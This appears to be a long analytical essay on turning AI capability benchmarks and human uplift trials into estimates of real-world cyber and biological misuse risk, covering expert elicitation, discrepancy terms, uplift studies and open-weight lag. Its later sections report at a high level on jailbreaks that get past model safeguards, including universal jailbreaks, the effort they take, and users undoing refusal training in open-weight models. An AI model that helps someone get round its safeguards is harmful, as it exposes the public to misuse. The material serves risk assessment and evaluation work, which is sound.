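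The experts' answers therefore describe an idealized model, and an analyst must still judge how it corresponds to a real one. That judgement adds uncertainty that the experts' ranges don't include.

### What the experts estimated

In seven of the nine scenarios, estimated total risk was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. The estimates rose further for a model that could reliably do every task in the benchmarks. AI didn't consistently help weaker attackers more than stronger ones, or the reverse.

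The two exceptions were espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies, where the estimated risk fell. The simulated experts argued that current AI might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall came from how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. The baselines often included a small chance of a very high value, whereas the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetric ranges.

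An invented example shows how this can reverse a result. Suppose the baseline gives a 90% chance of $1 million in damage and a 10% chance of $11 million, for an average of $2 million. A simulated expert's estimate with AI puts the typical damage higher, at $1.2 million, but with a narrow range around that figure. The average then falls by 40% even though the typical attack does 20% more damage, so the fall is weak evidence that AI makes anyone safer.

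The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical model became more capable. One possible reason is that a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. But their arguments suggest they also disagreed about how criminals behave. When estimating the number of attackers, some argued that the main obstacle to joining a ransomware operation isn't technical, because established groups may demand a deposit and victims have to take the group's name seriously. Others expected newcomers to work without an established group, and we can't tell from a model's hacking score which view is right.

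The experts' stated uncertainty was not always a good guide either. One might expect experts whose estimates are far from everyone else's to give wider ranges. Murray and colleagues calculated this correlation for each expert and found values from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Agreement among the experts wouldn't prove accuracy, because the whole group could be wrong.

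In the one scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their quantities were up to 70% lower, and their estimates of the increase in total risk were also much lower. The other eight scenarios rely only on simulated experts, so the finding of uplift in seven of nine scenarios mostly reflects one language model's predictions. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures but think the results can still help people compare risks and set priorities.

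### The adjustments inside an answer

When an expert says that a score implies a 40% chance of success, she has already adjusted for the attackers and defences she has in mind. Participants in the pilot asked what level of defence to assume, how skilled the average criminal group is at using AI, and how long the group has to succeed. They also asked whether the model could solve the task every time or only once. Experts who answer these questions differently can give different estimates even when they agree about the model, or reach the same estimate for different reasons.

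Suppose one expert thinks a group with the model would produce working malware 80% of the time and that defences would let half of it through. Another thinks the group would produce it 50% of the time and that defences would let 80% through. Both give a 40% chance of success. New data then show that defences let only 30% through. The first expert should lower her estimate to 24% and the second to 15%. An analyst who recorded only "40%" can't make either correction. She might also reduce the 40% to allow for defences, without realizing the experts had already done so.

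The later report reduced this problem by describing the scenario in more detail. The ransomware group has about ten people and resources of around $1 million, and its targets have 75 to 250 employees and a stated level of security. But the experts still had to decide how much weight to give weaker and stronger groups that fit that description. They also had to judge whether a model that is good at hacking would be good at negotiating a ransom, and many found this hard to infer from the benchmark.

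In both studies, the experts had to assume that attackers have full access to the model's capabilities. This makes their answers easier to compare, but anyone who uses the estimates has to adjust them for safeguards. Murray and colleagues left safeguards out because they thought determined attackers could get past those in use at the time, but they suggest including safeguards as they improve. They also left out how defenders might respond to AI, because they expected attackers to adopt it faster.

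A mapping from scores to probabilities therefore goes out of date when companies' defences or criminals' skill with AI change, even if the benchmark stays the same. The researchers intended their mapping to stay useful as models improve, but it can only do so while the assumptions behind the experts' answers hold.

The mapping also assigns the same risk to every model that can solve all the tasks, even if one can attack much better-defended networks than another.

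In October 2025, the report's "state of the art" was Claude Sonnet 4.5's 55% on 37 Cybench tasks and an OpenAI system's 12.5% on BountyBench. The researchers thought they had probably underestimated what the best AI could do, because the public BountyBench results didn't include newer models. AISI's later results with Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra on other, harder hacking tests show how far models have advanced since. An analyst using the mapping today should not treat the 2025 level as current. The estimates for a fully solved benchmark may be more relevant.

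### Asking about the gap itself

An analyst can instead ask experts how far the test result is likely to be from the field value, and in which direction. Medical statisticians have a method for this. In *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009) use it to combine studies that vary in quality and whose patients and treatments differ from those relevant to a health service. Analysts often exclude the worst studies and treat the rest as if they had no such problems, which discards some evidence and trusts the remainder too much.

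They first write down the target question, then describe an idealized version of each study, with the same patients and treatment but no errors in design or execution. Internal bias comes from differences between the real study and its idealized version, and external bias comes from differences between the idealized version and the target question, which can be in the population, treatment, comparison group or outcome. In AISI's tests on Zero Energy, the misconfigured router would be a source of internal bias and the absence of security staff a source of external bias.

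Experts complete a checklist, then give a range for each bias that they think is twice as likely to contain the true value as to miss it. Turner and colleagues chose this 67% range because people are better at judging such ranges than ones that should almost always contain the true value. They recommend that experts assess external bias without knowing the study's results. An expert on cyber attacks could judge the gap between a simulated network and real companies before seeing the score, so that a surprising score wouldn't influence her.

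Some biases add a fixed amount to the result, while others are proportional to the treatment's effect. Recruiting the treatment and comparison groups from different populations can produce an apparent effect even if the treatment does nothing, whereas giving a different dose changes the result only if the treatment works. In an uplift study, using a less capable AI system would be like giving a lower dose.

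Turner and colleagues tried the method on eight studies of an injection that prevents an immune reaction in some pregnant women. Only one was a randomized trial. Without adjustment, the pooled estimate was that the injection multiplied the odds of the reaction by 0.28, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.46. Adjusting for the biases that four assessors had estimated changed the figure only slightly, to 0.25 (0.11 to 0.56), but almost tripled its variance. The largest study, which had looked very precise, lost the most precision.

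In this case, the injection still appeared effective after the adjustment, but the conclusion was less certain. The four assessors' separate results were similar, ranging from 0.25 to 0.31. However, all four were the paper's authors, and people from different backgrounds might have disagreed more. The method takes each assessor about two hours per study, and the person who fills in the checklist needs at least three more.

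### A worked example with a discrepancy term

A statistical model can include the gap as a discrepancy term, an unknown quantity with its own probability distribution. The simplest version is

field value = test result + gap

Adding a gap directly to a probability could produce an impossible value, such as −10%. Statisticians avoid this by using log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Log-odds can take any value, and converting them back always gives a probability between 0 and 1.

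As an invented example, suppose a model succeeds in 60% of runs on a cyber range, and an analyst wants the success rate of criminal groups that have already entered a mid-sized company's network. The odds on the range are 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, and the log-odds are about 0.41. Experts judge that the gap in log-odds between the range and the field has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1. They therefore expect the odds in the field to be about 7 times lower than on the range, but think they could be anywhere from about 50 times lower to almost the same.

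The central estimate in log-odds is 0.41 − 2 = −1.59, which corresponds to a field value of about 0.17. The 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side, from −3.55 to 0.37, or from 0.03 to 0.59 as a probability. The range isn't symmetric around 0.17, and the average of the possible field values is about 0.21. The analyst should use the average to estimate expected yearly damage, because a risk model multiplies expected values.

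This calculation treats the score of 0.6 as exact. If it comes from 10 runs, it has a sampling variance in log-odds of about

1 ÷ (10 × 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.42

The variance of the gap is 1, so the total variance is 1.42 and the total standard deviation is 1.19. With 100 runs, the sampling variance falls to 0.04 and the total standard deviation to 1.02. The next table gives the resulting ranges.

| Runs | Standard deviation of the gap | Total standard deviation | 95% range for the field value |
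|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.19 | 0.02 to 0.68 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.02 | 0.03 to 0.60 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.00 | 0.03 to 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.04 to 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.07 to 0.37 |

Ninety more runs barely narrow the range if the gap stays just as uncertain. Halving the uncertainty about the gap narrows the range more and also makes further runs more worthwhile.

The analyst can ask the experts about each difference separately to learn which research would reduce the uncertainty most. Suppose they think that real defences change the log-odds by −1.8 (standard deviation 0.8), the attackers' skill by +0.3 (0.5), and restricted access to the model by −0.5 (0.33). The means add up to −2. If the three judgements are independent, the variances add up to 0.64 + 0.25 + 0.11 = 1, as before. If research settled the effect of defences, the standard deviation of the gap would fall from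 1 to 0.6. With only 10 runs, the total standard deviation would then be 0.88, which is lower than 100 runs can achieve without that knowledge.

Independence between judgements is often doubtful. Experts who underestimate how much defences matter may also overestimate how skilled criminals are, and both errors would make the estimate too high. If the correlation between these two judgements is 0.5, the variance of the gap rises from 1 to 1.4. Turner and colleagues also warn that ignoring a positive correlation in their own method makes the result look more certain than it is.

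Experts still need judgement to estimate the gap. If one thinks the mean gap is −1 and another −3, their central estimates for the field are 0.36 and 0.07, and the analyst can't tell from the score who is right. But she can see that they disagree about the gap and ask why. When a new model gets a different score, she can also substitute that score without repeating the whole process, provided the same gap still applies.

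It may not apply, because the size of the gap can depend on the score. In the earlier example, a skilled operator rescues half of the failed runs, and defenders then stop half of the attacks that would succeed. A score of 60% becomes 40% in the field, a gap of −0.8 in log-odds, while a score of 10% becomes 27.5%, a gap of +1.2. The gap changes sign even though the effectiveness of the operator and the defenders stays the same.

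Perfect scores cause another problem, because the log-odds of 100% are infinite. Statisticians often handle this by adding half a success and half a failure to the data. With a gap of −2, 10 successes in 10 runs give a field value of 0.74, while 100 successes in 100 runs give 0.96. The extra runs show that failures are rare on the range, but they provide no new information about defended companies. Once a model solves a test every time, the analyst needs a harder test or a new judgement about the gap.

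### Discounting the laboratory data

Another approach is to give laboratory data less weight than field data. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* describes an example from medicine by David Spiegelhalter and Nicky Best, in which the weight depends only on the type of study. A randomized trial gets a weight of 1, a study based on patient registries gets 0.5 and a series of individual cases gets 0.2.

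A power prior applies the same idea in Bayesian statistics, where an analyst expresses her prior beliefs as a probability distribution and updates it with data. The likelihood measures how well each possible success rate fits the laboratory data, and she raises it to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 1 gives laboratory runs the same weight as attempts in the field, and a power of 0 gives them no weight. With a power of 0.2, 6 successes in 10 laboratory runs count as 1.2 successes in 2 runs.

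Suppose the analyst also knows of 10 comparable attempts in the field, of which one succeeded. If she initially considers every success rate equally likely, her average estimate is 17% using only the field data, 36% if she also gives the laboratory runs full weight, and 23% if she weights those runs with a power of 0.2.

Giving the laboratory data less weight works best when they are noisy or only partly relevant but have no known tendency to be too high or too low. It doesn't correct a score that the analyst expects to be too high. Without field data, a power prior still centres the estimate near 60%, but with more uncertainty. Turner and colleagues criticize weighting by quality scores because it also doesn't account for the direction of a bias.

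A fixed power also lets a large test overwhelm the field data. If the model succeeds in 600 of 1,000 runs, a power of 0.2 counts those runs as 200 attempts, and the analyst's estimate rises to 58% even though nine of ten real attempts failed. With a discrepancy term, more runs don't remove the uncertainty about the gap. For a field success rate near 0.17 and a gap with a standard deviation of 1, an unlimited number of runs provides only about as much information as seven attempts in the field.

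## Whether the attacker resembles the people tested

The experts in SaferAI's pilot disagreed about whether criminals with limited skills could make good use of a capable model. Researchers can test this in human uplift studies, but the participants are volunteers, who may differ from attackers in skill, motives, teamwork and resources. Any of these differences could change how much AI helps.

### Novices in the laboratory and at the screen

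*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of novices in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and gave them five tasks that stand in for a procedure that could be misused. They randomly assigned 77 people to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have access to only the internet. Participants worked alone for eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

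Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed three core tasks, which was the main outcome. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (the risk ratio), with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

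Other outcomes leaned towards AI. In cell culture, one of the core tasks, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (P = 0.059). The AI group was also ahead on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, they fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, which gave a ratio of 1.42 for a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. In Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the team that ran the trial expresses some confidence that AI had no large effect and notes that many experts had predicted a larger one.

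*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a computer-based study, found a much larger effect. Novices worked on problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four task sets that allowed the comparison, novices with AI also beat experts without it, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

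In the study, ten people without a scientific background did the written tasks, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long coding task each, and the researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without AI. Alternating lets researchers compare each person's work with and without AI, but it protects less well than randomization against differences between the tasks. Ten people is also a small sample of novices, however many questions they answer.

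In UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts who used AI to write a laboratory protocol (step-by-step instructions) had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one compared with people who had only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). UK AISI also reports that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But it gives no sample size, success rate or comparison with people who lacked a model for the laboratory work, so an analyst can't calculate uplift from that finding.

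A small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory offers weak evidence in the same direction. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees without laboratory experience to carry out a three-day procedure. On the first attempt, three of the five with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, random assignment would still produce a gap at least this favourable to AI about 26% of the time. The second attempts are harder to interpret because experts helped people who were stuck, and because the paper gives the total for the group without AI as three, although its own counts add up to two.

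### Why the results diverge

Chance would be an unlikely explanation for the gap between the laboratory trial and the computer-based study if both had measured the same thing, since both intervals from the trial end at 2.62 and the other study's begins at 2.63. Differences between the models don't explain the gap well either. Participants in both studies could use o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, for at least part of the time, Claude Opus 4. The laboratory group's models had no safety classifiers, which should have made the models more helpful. Zhang and colleagues left safeguards in place, but 89.6% of their participants reported little difficulty in getting the information they wanted.

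The nature of the task is a better explanation. When the task is to answer a question, a model can do it alone, and the person only has to pass on the answer. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices who used them. In a laboratory, someone has to carry out each step by hand and notice when something looks wrong. Both groups in the trial by Hong and colleagues rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because people learn a manual technique better by watching it than by reading about it. On one task, the models often gave wrong information, and participants with AI requested their materials sooner but not more accurately.

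The institute's result for protocols belongs with the computer-based study, because a protocol is also a written answer. The figure of 4.7 is an odds ratio, which can look larger than the change in the success rate. If 10% of the internet group wrote a feasible protocol, it would mean that 34% of the AI group did, or 3.4 times the rate. If 50% of the internet group did, it would mean 82% of the AI group, or 1.6 times the rate.

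The two studies also used different measures of success. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy across many questions, whereas a participant in the laboratory trial had to finish three tasks to count as a success. Suppose AI raises the chance of completing each task from 40% to 45%, and the tasks are independent. The chance of completing all three then rises from 6.4% to 9.1%, or 1.4 times as high. Researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that increase. The chance of completing the whole sequence is closer to the probability in a risk model than accuracy on questions is, but a trial of ordinary size gives little information about it when success is rare.

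Differences between the participants may explain some of the rest. In the laboratory trial, 81% were undergraduates, half came from biological fields, and everyone had four hours of training in using AI. Some participants in the computer-based study already had experience evaluating language models or writing prompts for them. Neither study can show how much this mattered, because the studies differed in both their participants and their tasks. Researchers could find out by giving the same people both kinds of task.

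The laboratory trial is the better guide to scenarios that involve laboratory work, but only for novices using models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues caution against treating it as an estimate of the worst case.

### Hacking skill and skill with AI

The closest counterpart for cyber attacks is a randomized trial that RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. Its 157 participants, who had different skill levels, attempted three simulated attacks. Half of the participants had AI. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI, and most estimates of uplift were not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. RAND calls this limited evidence that novices gain more from AI.

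The novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. RAND suggests that AI gave them basic skills, or the motivation to carry on, rather than helping equally at every step. The difference between novices and others may already matter less. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that agents available in April 2026 solved the same challenges in under an hour each with little guidance.

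The NeuroGrid competition seems to show the same pattern on a larger scale. Over three days, teams tried to solve 36 hacking challenges, either without AI or by supervising AI agents. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes an analysis of the 958 human-only teams and 120 AI teams that attempted at least one challenge. About 73% of the AI teams solved one or more, compared with 46% of the human-only teams. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams overall, but only 1.69 times among the top 5%. The best human-only team solved more challenges than the best AI team.

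The teams chose which category to enter, so these ratios are not estimates of uplift. Suppose that skilled teams solve 40% of the challenges and beginners 5%, and that AI helps neither. If 80% of the AI teams are skilled but only 20% of the human-only teams are, the AI teams will solve 33% of the challenges and the human-only teams 12%, a ratio of 2.75 without any uplift. The ratios could also understate uplift, if the best hackers prefer to compete without AI.

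Comparing only the top teams doesn't solve this problem. A team's rank depends partly on whether it had AI, so the best AI teams may be moderately skilled people with a good agent, while the best human-only teams are veterans. The samples are also small. If the organizers took the top 5% of each category, they compared about 6 AI teams with about 48 human-only teams.

Whether AI helps weaker teams most depends on the measure. A ratio of solve rates has little room to grow when the starting rate is high. If human-only teams solved 10% of the challenges overall and 50% among elite teams, ratios of 3.2 and 1.69 would mean gains of 22 and about 35 percentage points, respectively. Speed in the same competition showed the opposite pattern from the ratios. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that AI teams completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks in the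 same time overall, but up to 4.1 times as many among elite teams.

Someone who knows little about hacking has more to gain from an AI assistant's help but may be worse at getting it. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, studied 41 of the 95 participants in a 24-hour university competition and analysed 2,299 messages from their chats with an AI assistant. They found that poor prompts and missing context often limited the results more than the model's reasoning did. Experienced participants gave the assistant more technical detail, while beginners tended to repeat their requests in the hope of a better answer. Under time pressure, many teams handed whole challenges to the assistant. Autonomous agents, which wrote their own prompts, would have come second in the competition.

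Experience with AI could partly make up for a lack of security knowledge. Some people with little security knowledge and a lot of AI experience got competitive scores, while people with moderate security knowledge who were new to AI solved few challenges. However, Tang and colleagues measured AI experience by how many security challenges people said they had solved with AI, which also partly measures security skill. Only nine people were in the most experienced group. Everyone in the study could use the assistant, so the results help explain how assistance fails but can't be used to estimate uplift.

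How much people use AI does not show how well they use it. In the laboratory trial, heavier users had 1.39 times the odds of succeeding at cell culture, but the interval runs from 0.71 to 2.73, so it is unclear whether they did better. UK AISI did find that heavier users were more successful. Neither comparison shows what heavier use causes. Use could look helpful because motivated people both use a model more and work harder, or it could look harmful because people who are struggling ask more questions.

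### Volunteers and attackers

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 researchers who had run or were running human uplift studies. The studies they discussed had a median of 110 participants, mostly recruited through partner organisations, social media or direct approaches. Researchers can't recruit the malicious or highly capable people they most want to learn about, so they study students or professionals instead. Cost can also be an obstacle. One interviewee who wanted to know how lawyers use AI recruited law students because lawyers' time was too expensive.

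Unlike real attackers, volunteers don't intend to harm anyone. Wanting to cause harm doesn't by itself make an attack succeed. Under the rule for deciding which differences belong in a causal model, an analyst can leave motive out if it affects success only through variables already in the model, such as hours worked, persistence and willingness to take risks.

Studies often set conditions that may not match an attacker's. Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol, and prohibited them from studying the tasks between sessions. Most participants in Zhang and colleagues' written tasks received hourly pay with no reward for good answers. An attacker might work for a year or give up after a week. He also has to hide what he is doing, and may go to prison if he fails. How these differences affect uplift is hard to predict. A persistent attacker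 might eventually succeed without AI, which leaves less for AI to add, but he might also be the most willing to keep correcting a model's mistakes.

Some researchers ask participants to play the part of an attacker. In the Amazon-led study *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), non-experts wrote plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Each participant received a persona with a life history and motives. Experts graded the plans without knowing which participants had used AI. The researchers confirmed material uplift only in the radiological field. A persona may help someone think through an attacker's choices, but it can't give them an attacker's determination or fear of arrest, and the outcome is again a written product.

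Some participants wrote a plan without AI and revised it with AI in a second session, and the researchers compared the two versions. No group revised its plans without AI, so part of any improvement may have come from having more time.

Participants in the laboratory trial worked alone and couldn't ask anyone for advice, whereas a criminal group can divide the work. Suppose AI raises one person's chance of solving a problem from 10% to 20%. If five people try independently and the group needs only one success, its chance rises from 41% to 67%, a gain of 26 percentage points rather than 10. If the group succeeds only when each of the five solves a different problem, its chance rises from 0.001% to 0.032%, which is 32 times as high but still tiny. A group may also need only one member who is good at using AI.

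To measure uplift for groups, researchers have to randomize whole groups, which makes large samples expensive. Gupta and colleagues cite an earlier RAND exercise with only 15 teams, which tested planning for biological attacks and found no significant effect of AI.

Studies may also provide resources that attackers lack. Hong and colleagues gave every participant a fully equipped laboratory and did not require them to set one up or acquire materials. The success rates therefore apply only to people who have already done both. The trial provides no evidence about how much, if at all, a model would help with those earlier stages.

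### What studies should record

CONSORT is a standard checklist for reporting randomized trials in medicine, and an extension for medical AI adds 14 items. Hong and colleagues followed the 2025 version of CONSORT. But STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, explicitly excludes randomized studies of people, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out. That paper proposes 33 guidelines to fill the gap.

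Those guidelines set a threshold of P = 0.005 for new causal claims. Among people who attended the laboratory trial regularly, the success rate for cell culture was 79.7% with AI and 62.5% without it (P = 0.025). Under that threshold, the result would need to be tested again before it could be considered an established effect. People also chose whether to attend regularly after they were randomized, so the regular attenders in the two groups may no longer be comparable.

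Published accounts often omit basic facts about the tests. One researcher who spoke to Paskov and colleagues complained that developers' reports often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned a project. Security and commercial secrecy explain some of these omissions, but an analyst needs these details to compare participants with attackers.

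For reweighting by skill, and by other characteristics, a study would need to record at least the following.

| Attribute | A way to record it | How attackers may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Skill in the field | A practical test before the study | Anything from beginners to professionals |
| Skill with AI | A test on an unrelated task | More practice, especially in later years |
| Persistence | Time spent on a very hard puzzle | Those who give up easily may already have dropped out |
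| Willingness to take risks | Choices that put part of a payment at stake | Probably greater, but limited by fear of arrest |
| Teamwork | Size of the group and its members' roles | Specialists may share the work |
| Resources | Money, equipment and free time | Anything from almost none to a state's budget |

Researchers should measure personal characteristics before anyone receives access to the AI, because using it can change them. If AI kept novices motivated in RAND's trial, the hours they worked were partly an effect of the AI. An analyst who controlled for those hours as if they were a fixed trait would remove some of the uplift from her estimate.

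Studies should also publish the results for each type of participant, as RAND did for the easiest attack. If 30% of the attackers in a scenario are novices and the rest resemble the technical participants, the reweighted uplift is 0.3 × 18 + 0.7 × 5 = 8.9 points. This figure is rough because the estimates behind it are uncertain and apply to one simulated attack.

Paskov and colleagues list several ways to handle differences in participants' skill with AI, including selecting participants by skill, randomizing separately within each skill level, and training everyone beforehand. Training makes results easier to interpret, but if it brings everyone to the same level, researchers can't see how uplift depends on skill. Randomizing within levels preserves the variation and is more useful for applying the result to real attackers.

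Only nine people completed the core sequence in the laboratory trial, far too few to divide by skill, so Hong and colleagues used only the cell culture results to look for traits that affected uplift. They found no clear sign that uplift depended on reasoning ability, biology experience or previous use of AI. This is weak evidence that such traits don't matter, because the trial was small and the participants were all chosen for their inexperience.

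### Attackers missing from the sample

Reweighting can't correct for a type of attacker who wasn't in the study, because there are no results from such people to weight. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Gupta and colleagues set both a minimum and a maximum level of education, which in most fields ruled out complete beginners. The results describe people within these limits, and the analyst needs other evidence about everyone else.

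The omission is most serious when the missing attackers cause most of the harm. Suppose 98% of attackers are amateurs who succeed in 0.1% of attempts, and 2% are professionals who succeed in 20%. If everyone makes the same number of attempts, the professionals account for about 80% of the successes. A study of amateurs might find that AI doubles their chance of success, which would raise total successes by about 20%. If AI also raised the professionals' rate from 20% to 24%, that would add another 16%, which the study would not measure.

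An analyst would need a separate study of skilled people to fill this gap. NeuroGrid included highly skilled teams, but its comparison isn't causal. Professional security testers could take part in a randomized trial and would probably resemble experienced criminals more closely than students do. They would still be a doubtful substitute for a state's best hackers, who have colleagues, tools and years of preparation that a trial can't reproduce.

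Trials also leave out future attackers, who may have more practice with AI than today's participants. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that people often confuse how well participants use AI today with how well they would use the same model after several years of practice. Another expected little uplift for someone who had never used AI, but possibly much more for the same person six months later. A developer that releases a model for download has to consider these future users, since people can keep using it for years. A trial that gives participants four hours of training provides little evidence about how much the model would help more experienced users.

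## Whether the attacker has the tester's model, budget and time

An attacker as skilled as the people in a study may still get less help from AI than they did, because testers often use a version of the model that isn't available to the public. For their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK AISI and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran the closed American models without the safeguards that the public versions have, so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do. Testers also decide how many tokens a run may use, and they seldom impose a deadline like the one an intruder faces once someone is looking for him.

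### Safeguards as part of the treatment

Access to a model that answers everything and access to one that refuses some requests are two different treatments, so reweighting by skill can't turn a result for one into a result for the other. How much they differ depends partly on whom the safeguards stop. In the earlier invented example, unrestricted access raised novices' success by 20 points and experts' by 5, and 30% of attackers were novices, which gave an uplift of 9.5 points. Suppose the safeguards stop every novice and half of the experts, and people who are stopped gain nothing. The uplift falls to

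0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 5 = 1.75 points

Safeguards that stopped half of each group would leave an uplift of 4.75 points. Stopping the people who would have gained most prevents more harm.

Other attackers get some of the help they want. In the earlier seven-step attack, if a model makes the six easy steps certain to succeed but refuses to help with the difficult one, the overall chance of success rises only from about 5% to 10%. If the model also raised the difficult step's chance of success from 10% to 50%, the overall chance would be 50%. Refusing to help with the difficult step can therefore remove most of the uplift, even if the model answers nearly every other question.

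Developers can also restrict some users more than others. OpenAI has GPT-6 Astra refuse a broader range of requests for cyber help from accounts it considers higher risk. In the company's tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its own rules, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But these are percentages of requests, and estimating risk requires the percentage of attackers who succeed. An attacker who makes hundreds of requests has more chances to get an answer, but also gives the company more chances to notice him.

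A developer can restrict a model's riskiest functions to users it has vetted. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that, after AISI published its results on Zero Energy, OpenAI said the institute had tested a pre-release version and the released model had stricter safeguards. Users who want broader access must pass an additional security review. In a selection diagram, this review adds an arrow from the user's identity to model access. An analyst would need to estimate how many attackers pass the review or use the account of someone who did, and a capability test provides no evidence about either.

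### How long safeguards hold

UK AISI has found a "universal" jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests, for every system it has tested, but the effort required varies widely. Its experts needed 10 minutes for the first of two models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, and more than 7 hours for the second. Both tests concerned biological misuse, which developers guard against more heavily than most other kinds. The institute often found safeguards in other areas much easier to get past, and some companies' models were far less well protected than others released at about the same time.

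In one public competition, more capable models weren't noticeably better at resisting attacks. Differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance between models. An analyst therefore can't assume that the most capable model has the strongest safeguards. An analyst also can't assume that a result for biology applies to hacking.

She also cannot convert seven hours directly into a probability. That is how long experts worked, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer. To estimate what share of attackers get unrestricted help, she would have to know how many have comparable skill, whether those who succeed share their method, and how quickly the developer finds and closes the gap. If the method keeps working, seven hours is a small part of a project that takes months, but if the developer closes the gap and bans the account every few days,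 the attacker has to start again each time.

Safeguards that eventually fail can still be useful because they delay attackers. UK AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders learn of a capability and when attackers can use it in practice. Companies can use that time to repair their software, sometimes with help from the same models. Its length depends on when attackers can get a comparable model without effective safeguards.

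### The lag of open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can download, run and modify it. The developer can't monitor those copies, ban their users or withdraw the model, and users can often undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. As a safeguard, the developer can still leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026, AISI reported that this worked for open-weight models of proteins, but that the effect might not last if users trained the models further.

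An attacker who uses an open-weight model is in much the same position as a tester who has switched off the safeguards, except that the model is usually weaker. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 how much weaker. AISI ran two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short cyber tasks and on its cyber ranges. It then matched each one to a closed model with similar results and counted the months between their releases.

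| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model for comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI summarizes the lag as 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The summary leaves out the last row. Sonnet 4.5 came out seven months before V4-Pro and wasn't the best closed model for cyber attacks, so V4-Pro's lag on this range was longer than seven months. AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has few ranges and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long task. It also thinks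 it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them. A separate study by Lyptus Research estimated a lag of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

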